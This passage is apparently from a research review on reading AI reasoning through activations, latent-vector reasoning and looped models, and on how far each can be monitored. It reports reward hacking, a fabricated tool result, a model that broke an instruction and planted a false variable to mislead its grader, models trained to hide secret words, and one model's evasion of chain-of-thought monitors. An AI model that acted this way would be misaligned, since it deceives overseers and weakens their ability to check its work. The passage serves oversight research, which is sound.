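- **Realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to sound more natural. The rate then fell or stayed the same in every test, though several of the differences were within the noise.

These checks are evidence that the descriptions track something related to tests. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that it need not be a belief. An activation that represented artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would give the same results in all three checks. The objection is reasonable because some of the flagged descriptions contain little beyond the observation that a task looks like SWE-bench. A model could recognise the format without concluding anything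 about whether its actions have real consequences.

The rates also don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. In the blackmail test, the descriptions showed awareness of being tested less often than the model's own text did, because a sample of 50 tokens can easily miss a short remark in a response of several thousand. Even descriptions of tokens right next to such a remark didn't mention a test.

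In a separate experiment, an AI agent tried to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Researchers had secretly trained it to aim for high scores from the model that grades answers during training. Without access to the training data, the agent found the cause in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools. An agent that could search the original training documents did well without an NLA, and adding one didn't help.

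### Covering more layers and longer transcripts

The compute and reading time required are a serious obstacle for long traces. An NLA generates about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token trace would mean generating 5 million tokens. Someone would then have to read or search 10,000 descriptions.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduces the number of descriptions by averaging activations over windows of up to 256 tokens. With 64-token windows, the same trace would need 157 descriptions, or about 79,000 tokens if each is still 500 tokens long.

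The best window length depends on how many tokens carry the information. In one test, a broken tool prevented Qwen3-8B from completing an office task, and the model made up a result. Descriptions from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to reveal the fabrication, so wider windows helped until they became longer than the passage. In another test, models trained to conceal a secret word represented it most clearly at the start of their reply, and averaging over more tokens diluted it. Averaging would also dilute a brief doubt in a reasoning trace, as it does when a probe averages its scores.

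Bazzani and Mossing also made three other changes:

- The verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers instead of one. This made it better at finding secret words and concepts that were clearer in early layers.
- It receives a weighted average of activations from all earlier positions, with weights that it learns. This improved guesses about when a book was written and made little difference elsewhere.
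- In the last 50 training steps, a language model rewards claims that match the text and penalises false ones. The share of accurate claims rose substantially. When the researchers used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

Together, these changes improved results on most of the evaluations, but neither they nor longer training helped with deciding whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. On mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B had to answer without written reasoning, the descriptions mentioned a plausible method less often late in training, even though the reconstructions were still improving. Training rewards whatever helps to rebuild the activation, which may not be what an auditor needs to know.

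### Identifying an activation is not describing it truly

NLA descriptions invent many details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the claims made by four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They also tested whether a language model could answer questions about the original text from the descriptions alone:

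| Model under study | Correct answers from the description | Claims that the text doesn't support or contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

The descriptions are useful but mostly unsupported. For a text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description correctly indicated that the passage was giving a real name, but it included three invented names. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs, false claims and writing errors increased as the reconstructions improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs.

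These figures apply to claims about the text. A claim about what the model is about to write could be correct without support in the text. But the high error rate among claims that can be checked is a reason to distrust claims about the model's internal state, which are much harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more often true.

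Part of the problem lies in the training objective. If both vectors have length 1 and μ is the average of all activations that fit a description, the lowest possible expected error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose an activation can point right, left, up or down with equal probability. Without a description, the average is zero and the error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but right and left still average to zero, so the error is still 2. The verbalizer gets no reward for this true and useful statement. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy version of the activation and has it remove the noise using the description, so knowing that the direction is horizontal helps. Flow-NLA kept most of the descriptions' usefulness and limited the growth in false claims.

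Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't establish that a description is true because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation while explaining it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a related problem by using an NLA's reconstructor to rebuild vectors from competing descriptions and comparing them with the real activation. The right description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat versions of itself with one false claim only 60.2% of the time.

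In the toy trace for 17 × 6 + 8, this would mean the judge could easily tell a description of line 4 from one of an unrelated conversation, but often couldn't tell whether the description should say 102 or 92. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, the 60.2% is not clearly different from chance. The result comes from a draft that tests one NLA, so it needs repeating. The test was generous in one respect, because it used the real activation for comparison, which a human auditor never has.

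### Steering by editing a description

An intervention can test whether a description has any connection to what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit the description, rebuild both versions with the reconstructor R, and use the difference as a steering vector:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Opus 4.6 normally completes a certain couplet with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description at the end of the first line, replacing the rabbit, its habit and its carrots with a mouse, its house and some cheese. The model then rhymed on the new words about half the time. A second experiment is more informative because the edit didn't name the desired output. The user asked for an odd number, but the prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty"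 in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often.

Vitenko used this method to build the edited-description vector discussed earlier from just 35 paragraph breaks in a single trace, then applied it to all other questions. On GSM8K, the vector reduced token use by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. When converted for larger Qwen3 models, with up to 235 billion parameters, it reduced token use by 30% to 35% on MATH problems but lowered accuracy on competition problems by 3 to 7 points at every size.

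The descriptions contained information about the coming step. The word "Wait" appeared in 43.6% of them when the next paragraph began with it, and in 1.7% when the next paragraph expressed no doubt. But the steering result doesn't show that the descriptions were accurate, because Vitenko did not test whether the same edit to a generic, handwritten text would produce an equally good vector. One description correctly conveyed that the model had just found a contradiction, but then quoted a sentence that was not in the trace.

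NLAs trained mostly on other text may also work less well on reasoning traces. Vitenko's NLA explained 63% of the variance in activations from web pages and chats, but only 30% in activations from reasoning traces. Its descriptions therefore leave out much more of what the activations contain when the text is a reasoning trace, which is the kind of text this steering targets.

### What the text leaves out

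Several results suggest that having a stronger model read the text may reveal more than examining a model's activations. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, a book's period and a writer's native language. It did better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, with almost every wording of the question. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the text alone, so the information was in the text and the smaller model couldn't report it.

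*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested more directly whether the tools help an AI agent predict if a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour. The agent had either the transcript alone or the transcript plus an NLA, SAE features or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). According to Bazzani and Mossing, the tools they cite from this work, including NLAs, gave no improvement over the transcript alone. Anyone with access to the model could also run it on the changed prompt instead of predicting the result.

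The case for reading activations is stronger when training has taught a model something that it doesn't write down. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models that had learned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". To check whether the verbalizer was just reconstructing nearby text, a risk with any such method, the paper compared how often the descriptions named each secret word. They named a model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's secret word at no more than 2.8%. The autoencoders had trained only on the original models, before those models learned to conceal anything.

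In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. They could recover what the fine-tuning was for before the model had generated any tokens, when there was no trace to read. But the secrets trained into these models were deliberately simple, and finding one planted word is easier than finding an unknown motive in thousands of tokens of reasoning.

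The two positions differ most on motives. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True". Anyone who reads the code can see that the variable is false. According to the NLA descriptions, the model was also thinking about how to mislead a grader. That would be important to know, but the code can't confirm it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat descriptions as hypotheses and look for independent evidence. In the Russian case, that evidence was faulty training examples that the researchers could read.

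## Can reasoning in continuous vectors be decoded?

In latent reasoning, a model passes on its intermediate steps as vectors rather than text, so there is no written trace of them and a monitor would have to rely from the start on tools that inspect the model's internals. Looped models reason this way by rerunning their layers on the same token. Two other methods, Coconut and CODI, keep the token-by-token form of ordinary reasoning but replace the words with vectors.

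### Feeding a vector back in place of a word

A language model normally uses its last activation, h, to sample a word, then takes that word's vector as its next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, which skips the word and uses h itself as the next input. One marker starts this process, which repeats for a fixed number of steps, and a second marker switches the model back to using words.

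Unlike written traces, Coconut's reasoning steps involve no random sampling or discrete tokens, so gradients can flow from the answer back through every step, but the steps are no longer readable.

Training starts from written solutions and replaces one step at a time. For 17 × 6 + 8, with one vector per step, the stages would be:

| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17 × 6 = 102, 102 + 8 = 110, answer 110 |
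| 1 | vector, 102 + 8 = 110, answer 110 |
| 2 | vector, vector, answer 110 |

The loss covers only the remaining text, so, as Hao and colleagues point out, it rewards a vector for making that text more likely, not for encoding the step it replaced.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, train in a single stage. One network learns two tasks. As the teacher, it writes the steps in words and answers. As the student, it produces six vectors and answers. A third loss term pulls the student's activations h_S towards the teacher's h_T at one token, the colon in "The answer is:", across all M layers:

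L = α · L_teacher + β · L_student + γ · (1/M) Σ |h_T − h_S|

The third term adjusts only the student's side. The training solutions leave out the last step because a teacher that had just written "102 + 8 = 110" could copy the 110 to the colon, leaving little of the reasoning in its activation there. CODI also passes each vector through a small extra network before feeding it back.

CODI answered 43.7% of GSM8K problems correctly with GPT-2 (124 million parameters), compared with 44.1% for written steps and 19.1% for direct answers. With Llama 3.2 1B, it answered 55.6% correctly, compared with 61.6% for written steps.

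Both methods have stayed small and task-specific for several reasons. They need written solutions for training, and CODI's main training set is 385,000 arithmetic problems with solutions in bare equations. Researchers usually train a separate model for each dataset and fix the number of vectors in advance. Training is also slow because each vector is the input for the next one. Coconut needs n + 1 sequential passes for n vectors, whereas a model can process a whole written solution in parallel. Coconut has also gained little from a larger model. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) reports that Llama 3.2 1B trained with Coconut scored 35.7% on GSM8K-style arithmetic, compared with 59.4% for written reasoning.

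### An 8 in the third vector and a 16 in the fifth

Interpretability researchers used three-step arithmetic problems to examine a CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 more people, and then every member recruits 2 others. The solution is 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. The researchers generated 1,000 such problems from 20 templates, with numbers from 1 to 10.

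The logit lens gave a high probability to 8 at the third vector and 16 at the fifth. Across all problems, the intermediate values had high probability at these two positions, even when the final answer was wrong. Most of the other words the lens produced had very low probability and no clear meaning. The final answer didn't appear in the vectors, which fits the missing last step in CODI's training.

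Activation patching showed that the model uses these values at the third and fifth vectors, and not other details of the problem. The researchers replaced a vector with its average over other problems. If those problems had the same intermediate value, accuracy didn't change. If they had a different value, accuracy fell, but only when the researchers replaced the third or fifth vector.

A more specific test replaced the fifth vector with the average vector for another value. If a 20 replaces the 16, the model should answer 8 + 20 = 28. The model gave the predicted answer much more often than with a random vector, though not very often. The question still contained the original numbers, and the model can partly work out the answer from the question alone.

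To limit that second route, the researchers averaged the question's activations over 50 versions of each template, which obscured the specific numbers in the question. Accuracy fell from 55% to almost zero. Restoring the original vectors raised it to about 20%, and vectors averaged from other problems with the same intermediate values worked just as well. This suggests that the two intermediate values account for nearly everything the vectors contribute in this test, but the vectors don't carry the whole computation.

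Linear probes support the same account in a much smaller model. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer CODI model on chains of arithmetic with known intermediate values. When the chain had one such value, a probe could identify it at all six vectors with confidence close to 1. However, patching restored correct answers only at the opening marker and the first vectors, so a value can stay readable at positions where changing it no longer affects the answer.

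The researchers who found the 8 and the 16 warn that decoding may become harder in more capable models with broader training. Their model learned to reason in words and in vectors at the same time, which may have kept the vectors close to words. A model trained by reinforcement learning alone, without written reasoning to learn from, might develop representations that the logit lens can't decode.

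### Are the vectors needed at all?

A decoded vector explains little if the model would give the same answer without it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore stopped the latent reasoning of two models, Coconut and CODI, after zero to five vectors instead of six. They used arithmetic problems and two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, which ask whether something belongs to a category. On the puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no vectors as with six. Models that reasoned in words needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning before their answer stopped changing.

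This finding weakens the best-known claim for Coconut. On ProsQA, Coconut with GPT-2 scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. Hao and colleagues attribute this to a breadth-first search, in which one vector represents several possible next steps and later vectors eliminate the wrong ones. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models in which the same weights could answer directly, after written steps, or after vectors. On the puzzles, direct answers scored within 0.4 points of latent reasoning. The advantage over ordinary direct-answer models therefore probably comes from training on written solutions. The model might still search while it processes the question, which doesn't require the vectors.

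On arithmetic, stopping early did change the answers. The three-mode models nevertheless gained little from their vectors:

| Method and base model | Latent reasoning minus direct answer (points) | Latent reasoning minus written reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | −0.3 | −19.2 |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | +0.9 | −29.3 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | +5.9 | −3.5 |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | −2.4 | −19.9 |

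The two results are compatible. A model that has only learned to answer after six vectors may depend on them, even if the same network could have learned to answer directly about as well. The benefit of the vectors also varies with the training. When the team that found the 8 and the 16 made the same comparison with its own CODI training on Llama, the vectors raised accuracy on GSM8K from 36.7% to 41.6%.

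### Finding the solution in the vectors

An 8 and a 16 are easier to find when every problem has the same structure. For ordinary arithmetic problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe took the ten words that the logit lens ranked highest at each vector and searched backwards from the answer. They required each step's result to appear at some vector and its operands to appear earlier.

Decoding the vectors produced a complete valid solution for 93% of the problems that Coconut with GPT-2 answered correctly when operands could also come from the question, and for 65% when all operands had to appear in the vectors. For the other three models, the rates were 65% to 71% and 8% to 17%, respectively. These models mostly store results in the vectors, and the operands appear only in the question.

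As a control, they searched for solutions to other problems and found the best of five only 2% to 8% of the time. This control is somewhat lenient because another problem's solution mostly uses numbers that aren't in the question, so more of its numbers have to appear in the vectors by chance. When a model answered wrongly, the correct solution was still present in 24% to 36% of cases.

A monitor wouldn't have the correct solution to search for. The second method, called forward chaining, does without it. On the team problem it would work like this:

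1. Take the highest-ranked whole number at each vector, such as the 8 and the 16.
2. List the calculations that could have produced it from the question's numbers, earlier results or numbers at the previous vector. For 16, both 8 × 2 and 8 + 8 are possible.
3. Change a number in the question and run the model again. If every member recruits 3 people instead of 2, the multiplication gives 24, while 8 + 8 is still 16. A 24 at that vector therefore supports the multiplication. Each step gets three such tests.
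4. Link the confirmed steps backwards from the answer.

On 460 suitable problems, forward chaining found a complete trace for 93% of the correct answers by Coconut with GPT-2 when at least one of the three tests per step had to succeed, and for 67% when all three had to. It found traces for wrong answers up to 62 percentage points less often, so a failed search suggests that the answer may be wrong. When Llama replaced GPT-2 as the base model, the rate of finding traces fell by up to 49 points for Coconut but changed by at most 8 points for CODI.

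Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the models use these traces to reach their answers. The tests change the question without directly editing the vectors, so they show that a vector tracks a particular calculation. Only patching could show that the answer depends on that vector.

### Longer chains leave fewer visible steps

The chains in Liang and Pan's study start from one number and repeatedly apply

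s_t = s_{t−1} · x_t + 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50.

When a chain had two intermediate values, the vectors contained both. In longer chains, up to 31 steps, only the last one or two values were readable. Giving the model as many as 20 vectors didn't make the earlier values readable.

A rough summary of the earlier steps is often enough to predict the answer, because multiplication can merge different values. If the multiplier is 10, then 1, 6, 11 and so on up to 46 all give the same remainder, so the later steps don't depend on which of these ten values came before. Only 20 of the 49 possible multipliers keep all values distinct, so a merge has usually happened within the last step or two.

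Dividing by a prime number such as 41 removes these merges, so the whole history matters. The model's accuracy then dropped sharply, and no intermediate values were readable. Liang and Pan found the same contrast when they replaced the arithmetic with arbitrary lookup tables. The model may therefore never have computed the missing steps in the longer chains, rather than computing them in a form the logit lens could not read. Either way, decoding the vectors would reveal only the end of the calculation.

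### Swapping and deleting vectors

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, gave models the reasoning from a different question and measured their accuracy on MMLU:

| Model | Written reasoning, before and after the swap | Coconut vectors, before and after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% |
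| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% |

They conclude that the vectors are placeholders. That seems right for these models on this exam, but the models had learned latent reasoning on PrOntoQA, one of the datasets where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the vectors almost unnecessary. Training on arithmetic may still produce vectors with real content, as the patching experiments on CODI suggest.

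Zhang, Tang and colleagues also argue that Coconut encourages shortcuts. After training on questions where option C was correct 75% of the time, about 70% of a model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after balanced training. But they didn't train a model with written reasoning on the same biased questions, so the bias may come from the data and have little to do with the vectors.

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one vector at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI models of up to 4 billion parameters. This changed 10% to 20% of GSM8K answers, or more, in several models, but mostly fewer than 10% of answers to questions about everyday knowledge. Some of these changes may reflect general disruption, because an all-zero vector is unlike anything the model normally produces.

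They also measured how a change at one step affected the answer probabilities at each later step. In written reasoning, the change mainly affected the next step, but in latent reasoning the effect often skipped steps. In Coconut, it often went from an early vector straight to the last. The vectors therefore needn't form a chain in which each one contains the next line of a solution.

Whether a vector seems to represent several answers at once depends on how it is read. For yes-or-no questions, Li and colleagues used the smaller of the two answer probabilities as a score, so a 70–30 split scores 0.3. The model's own answer probabilities favoured one side from early on. When they instead inserted the vector into a separate prompt and read off the next word, both answers kept noticeable support until the last step.

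### Compact thoughts or unreadable ones?

The online essay *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?* argues that written reasoning will become unreadable anyway as training optimises models more heavily. A vector that replaces a whole sentence might then be easier to interpret, because a researcher could examine it alone instead of untangling many tokens that attend to each other. The essay gives this main point about an 80% chance of being false. One commenter doubts that the vectors compress a thought at all. Another objects that words force a model to pass through states that people can understand, and that vectors remove this constraint.

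The values 8 and 16 are the best evidence for the optimistic view. Each is stored at a known position and keeps its effect when a researcher moves it to another problem. Examining six vectors is also far less work than resampling 150 sentences, and a natural language autoencoder would have to write six descriptions instead of thousands. But most of the vectors in that experiment had no clear interpretation, and some effects skip steps, so interpreting one vector alone is risky. Later positions can also attend to the keys and values stored at each latent step, so there is more to decode than the vector.

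Zhang, Tang and colleagues plotted Coconut's vectors and found them far from the model's word embeddings. This is weak evidence for the pessimistic view that vectors will drift away from anything word-like once training no longer ties them to words. The vectors were just as far away in a model without any latent training, because the distance comes from using a last-layer activation as an input. The distance also doesn't stop the logit lens from working, since the lens compares vectors with the output layer rather than the input embeddings.

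In an ablation, Liang and Pan removed the loss that aligns student and teacher, and the late intermediate values stayed readable. When they also removed the teacher's written task, the values could no longer be read. This is consistent with written reasoning keeping the vectors readable, although the model may also have learned the task less well without it.

Tying vectors to written steps also affects their geometry. In *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between consecutive vectors in GPT-2 models. The distances tended to shrink in CODI, while in Coconut they grew abruptly partway through. Adding a training signal that matched each vector to its written step made both patterns steadier. However, steadier patterns don't make the vectors readable, and the researchers don't claim that they correspond to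 better reasoning.

The effect of model size is mixed. Forward chaining worked much worse for Coconut on Llama than on GPT-2, but about equally well for CODI on both. However, CODI's vectors on Llama spread their probability over many more words. For a typical problem, Dilgren and Wiegreffe needed the top 5,000 words to cover 90% of the probability, compared with ten or fewer for the other three models.

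All these models learned from written solutions, except in the ablation on a three-layer network. There is therefore little evidence about vectors trained only to produce correct answers, where the pessimists expect the most drift. Researchers could test this by training the same network with and without written steps until both versions are equally accurate, then comparing how many steps they can confirm in each by forward chaining.

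## What changes when a model loops its layers?

A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs some of its layers several times before it writes each word. It still writes its reasoning in words, unlike Coconut and CODI.

### More layers between words

Suppose a model has 20 layers and runs all of them four times per token. The output of layer 20 goes back into layer 1 three times, and only after the fourth run does the output layer turn it into probabilities for the next word. The forward pass is then 20 × 4 = 80 layers deep, although the model stores parameters for only 20. If only some of the layers loop, the depth is

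depth = fixed layers + loops × looped layers

Two open models appear in most of the research. Ouro-2.6B runs all 48 of its layers four times, for a depth of 192. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, has two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after it, so 16 loops give a depth of 2 + 16 × 4 + 2 = 68.

In Coconut, the vector becomes the input at a new position, and the model can add any number of such positions before it writes a word. A looped model keeps the vector at the same position and must choose a token when the loops finish. A monitor therefore still has a trace to read, but the model can do more computation between two words. For 17 × 6 + 8, a looped model might compute 102 in one loop, add 8 in the next and write only "110".

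The two models also treat the prompt differently. Ouro takes it in once, and each later loop receives only the previous loop's output. Huginn starts from random numbers and receives the encoded prompt, e, again in every loop:

Ouro: h ← f(h)  Huginn: h ← f(h, e)

### Two readings of the same activation

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for reasoning steps inside Huginn. They made it answer problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 immediately, so any intermediate result had to stay inside the network. They decoded the activation after each layer with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which first sends the activation through the two layers that Huginn runs after the loop.

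The two lenses gave inconsistent readings. After the first three looped layers, the logit lens produced many digits, but after the fourth it produced words such as "friendships" and "impulse". The coda lens produced almost only digits after the fourth layer and almost no digits after the first two. This pattern repeated in every loop. The coda lens probably works after the fourth layer because the final layers normally take their input from there. A lens can therefore produce meaningless output even when the activation contains the information.

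Lu and colleagues also examined 67 correctly answered problems with one-digit results. If Huginn solved 2 × 3 + 1 in steps, the intermediate result, 6, should become likely before the final answer, 7. Instead, both became likely within the first few loops, with the final answer generally ahead. The order reversed around the sixth loop in most examples, which might mean the model was revising its answer, but the researchers found no clear evidence of step-by-step reasoning.

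Huginn may do little reasoning inside its loops for the study to find. It solved only 19% of these arithmetic problems. On GSM8K without written reasoning, its accuracy rose from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32, and adding more loops, up to 256, didn't improve it further. With written reasoning, it reached 24.9% under strict grading. The study is therefore weak evidence about models that can do more inside their loops.

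### Which tools need a version for each loop

Resampling, AttriCoT and forced answers use only the text and the output probabilities, so they work unchanged on looped models. Tools that read activations may need changes, because a layer's activations may not mean the same thing in every loop.

A looped model's internal state is easiest to read at the end of a loop, because the model's own output layers normally process it from there and can be used to decode it. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) decoded every loop of eight models this way. In six of them, 76% to 89% of the generated tokens had already reached their final top choice after the first loop. In Huginn, 33% had done so after one loop, and 90% only after 8 to 11 of its 16 loops. Attention heads in the last looped layer kept their roles from loop to loop in all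 eight models, so a description of what one of these heads does in one loop should largely hold in the others.

Reading the middle of a loop takes more care. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used a lens that estimates how an activation h_v influences the activation h_t at a later target layer:

J = average of ∂h_t/∂h_v over 1,000 texts

Multiplying an activation by J predicts its contribution at the target, which the output layer can turn into words. On Ouro, a lens aimed at the end of the last loop showed only punctuation in the first three loops. Lenses aimed at the end of each loop showed much more. For a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the first loop contained words such as "boots" and "footwear", and the second contained "Italy", which was not in the prompt and looks like an unwritten reasoning step.

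Ouro needs a separate lens for each loop because it is trained so that a next word can be read out at the end of every loop. The following loop then re-encodes the content, and a single linear map can't track it across that boundary. Huginn has no such boundary, though a lens still works only about two loops ahead. The lenses that Wang and Reid fitted for different Huginn loops were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991, so one lens can be used for every loop if the researcher moves its target along with the loop.

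Edits to activations have similar limits. On Ouro, researchers must repeat an edit in every remaining loop because each loop tends to restore the original content. On Huginn, an edit lasts about two loops because the prompt is repeatedly fed back in. When Wang and Reid replaced that prompt with a different one from the twelfth loop onwards, Huginn answered the new prompt every time. Steering a looped model towards correct answers may be difficult for other reasons. Kirin tried seven kinds of steering direction on an Ouro model, and none consistently changed how often the model succeeded, although the tests were small.

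Whether a probe or SAE can be reused across loops depends on whether each layer's activations converge. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that each layer's activations quickly approached a fixed point in Huginn and two other models. A probe or SAE trained on one late loop of these models should therefore also work on the next. In Ouro-1.4B the activations kept drifting, so it is safer to train a separate SAE for each layer in each loop. With 24 layers and four loops, that means 96 SAEs instead of 24. Convergence can differ even within a model family. Olszowiec and colleagues found that activations settled for 93% to 96% of tokens in Ouro-2.6B but only 10% to 19% in Ouro-1.4B.

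Attribution graphs grow even faster, because features in any layer can link to features in any later layer. One pass through 24 layers has 276 such pairs of layers, and four passes have 4,560.

The studies disagree about whether harder problems need more loops. Olszowiec and colleagues found almost no difference between the easiest and hardest MATH problems in how often the top token changed. In Wang and Reid's examples on Ouro, a fact about the Eiffel Tower appeared after one loop, the answer "Italy" appeared in the second, and the answer to 47 + 38 settled only in the fourth. The results probably differ because written solutions consist mostly of easy tokens, even for hard problems, whereas Wang and Reid's examples required an immediate answer.

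### Decoding a chain of steps and then editing it

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) combined the logit lens with activation patching to check whether looped models use the values that the lens finds in them. They trained three-layer looped models, using only final answers, on the kinds of remainder arithmetic and lookup tables that Liang and Pan had used with CODI. In a third task, the models followed a chain of relations through a knowledge graph, for example from a person to an employer to a city.

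Most of the detailed analysis concerns the knowledge graph, where training covered chains of up to 11 relations. One of the two designs, which receives the input again in every loop, kept the current entity at a marker at the end of the input. The logit lens identified that entity in every loop, even on chains longer than those in training. The researchers then replaced the marker's activation with one from another example. If the other example had reached Paris and the next relation was "country", the model should continue with France. The model followed these altered chains with high accuracy.

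The other design takes in the input once and stores each new entity at the position of the relation that produced it. On chains of 14 relations, replacing the activation at the fifth position led 73% of the time to the answer expected from the altered chain.

Patching also showed that a value can stay readable after the model has lost the ability to compute with it, a problem that decoding alone would have missed. In this second design, the logit lens could still identify an early entity 97% of the time after further loops. But when the researchers copied that older activation to a later position, the score for the correct next entity was 0.04, compared with 0.65 for a fresh copy. Adding one particular direction to the old activation raised the score to 0.70.

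Both designs failed on much longer chains, partly because they rarely recovered from a mistake. If each step fails 5% of the time and the model never recovers, a chain of 30 steps succeeds 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21% of the time.

On some remainder and lookup tasks, the models gave correct answers even though many intermediate values were hard to decode. This is probably because different values can lead to the same answer, as in Liang and Pan's CODI model. But these networks are tiny, and large language models may organise their loops differently.

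### Do more loops make the trace less informative?

If more reasoning happens inside the loops, the written trace might reveal less about why the model chose its answer. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested this by giving models extra information, such as a user's guess at the answer. A second language model then judged whether the trace showed that the answer relied on that information.

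Suppose the extra information raises the success rate from 20% to 50%. At least (50 − 20) / 50 = 60% of the successes depend on it. If the monitor detects this dependence in 45% of the successes, the monitorability score is 45 / 60 = 0.75, out of a maximum of 1.

The researchers ran two Ouro reasoning models with four, six and eight loops on eight tasks. Under stress tests that discouraged the models from revealing their reasons, more loops lowered the score on three tasks and made little difference on the other five. Neither shorter traces nor lower accuracy explained the declines. But Ouro was trained with four loops, and Blayney and colleagues found that its internal behaviour drifts when it runs many more, so some of the decline may come from running the models outside their training range.

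A comparison with models that don't loop avoids that problem. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice, averaged 81% without stress tests, while six models without loops averaged between 67% and 77%. The models also differ in training and ability, so this result shows only that a looped model isn't necessarily harder to monitor. Wang and colleagues also cite a post by Nick Kuhn and others (2026) that reports the opposite in one setting.

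### GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. Hashim (2026) writes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the report's source was an unnamed person with knowledge of the model's development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", but he didn't deny that the model uses loops. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that Pachocki and several colleagues said they had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki also promised to share more about the architecture later.

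OpenAI's own measurements concern the model's behaviour. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, with more control over its chain of thought and a lower likelihood of including incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's alignment evaluations overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The overview doesn't mention looping.

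None of these statements shows how much looping contributed to the drop, because a more capable model may need fewer written steps whatever its architecture. Wang and colleagues cite tests by Nanda and by Rohan Subramani in which Astra solved multi-step problems without a chain of thought, but either looping or greater capability could explain that result. Separating the two effects would require comparing versions of the model that differ in their loops and are otherwise as similar as possible.

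The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the reasoning behind Pachocki's reply. If a four-layer model runs its middle two layers three times, the order is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, which is as many layers of computation as in an ordinary eight-layer model. If GPT-4 had 120 layers (a guess, since OpenAI hasn't published the number), Astra would have at most 240 between one written token and the next. A plan that needed 1,000 layers in series would still have to pass through the text several times.

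This is a good argument that Astra still depends on its written reasoning for long problems. But outsiders can't check the depth, and a plan that passes through the text may not be recognisable there. Tools for examining a model's internals can also be harder to apply to loops than to the same number of ordinary layers, as the lenses on Ouro show.

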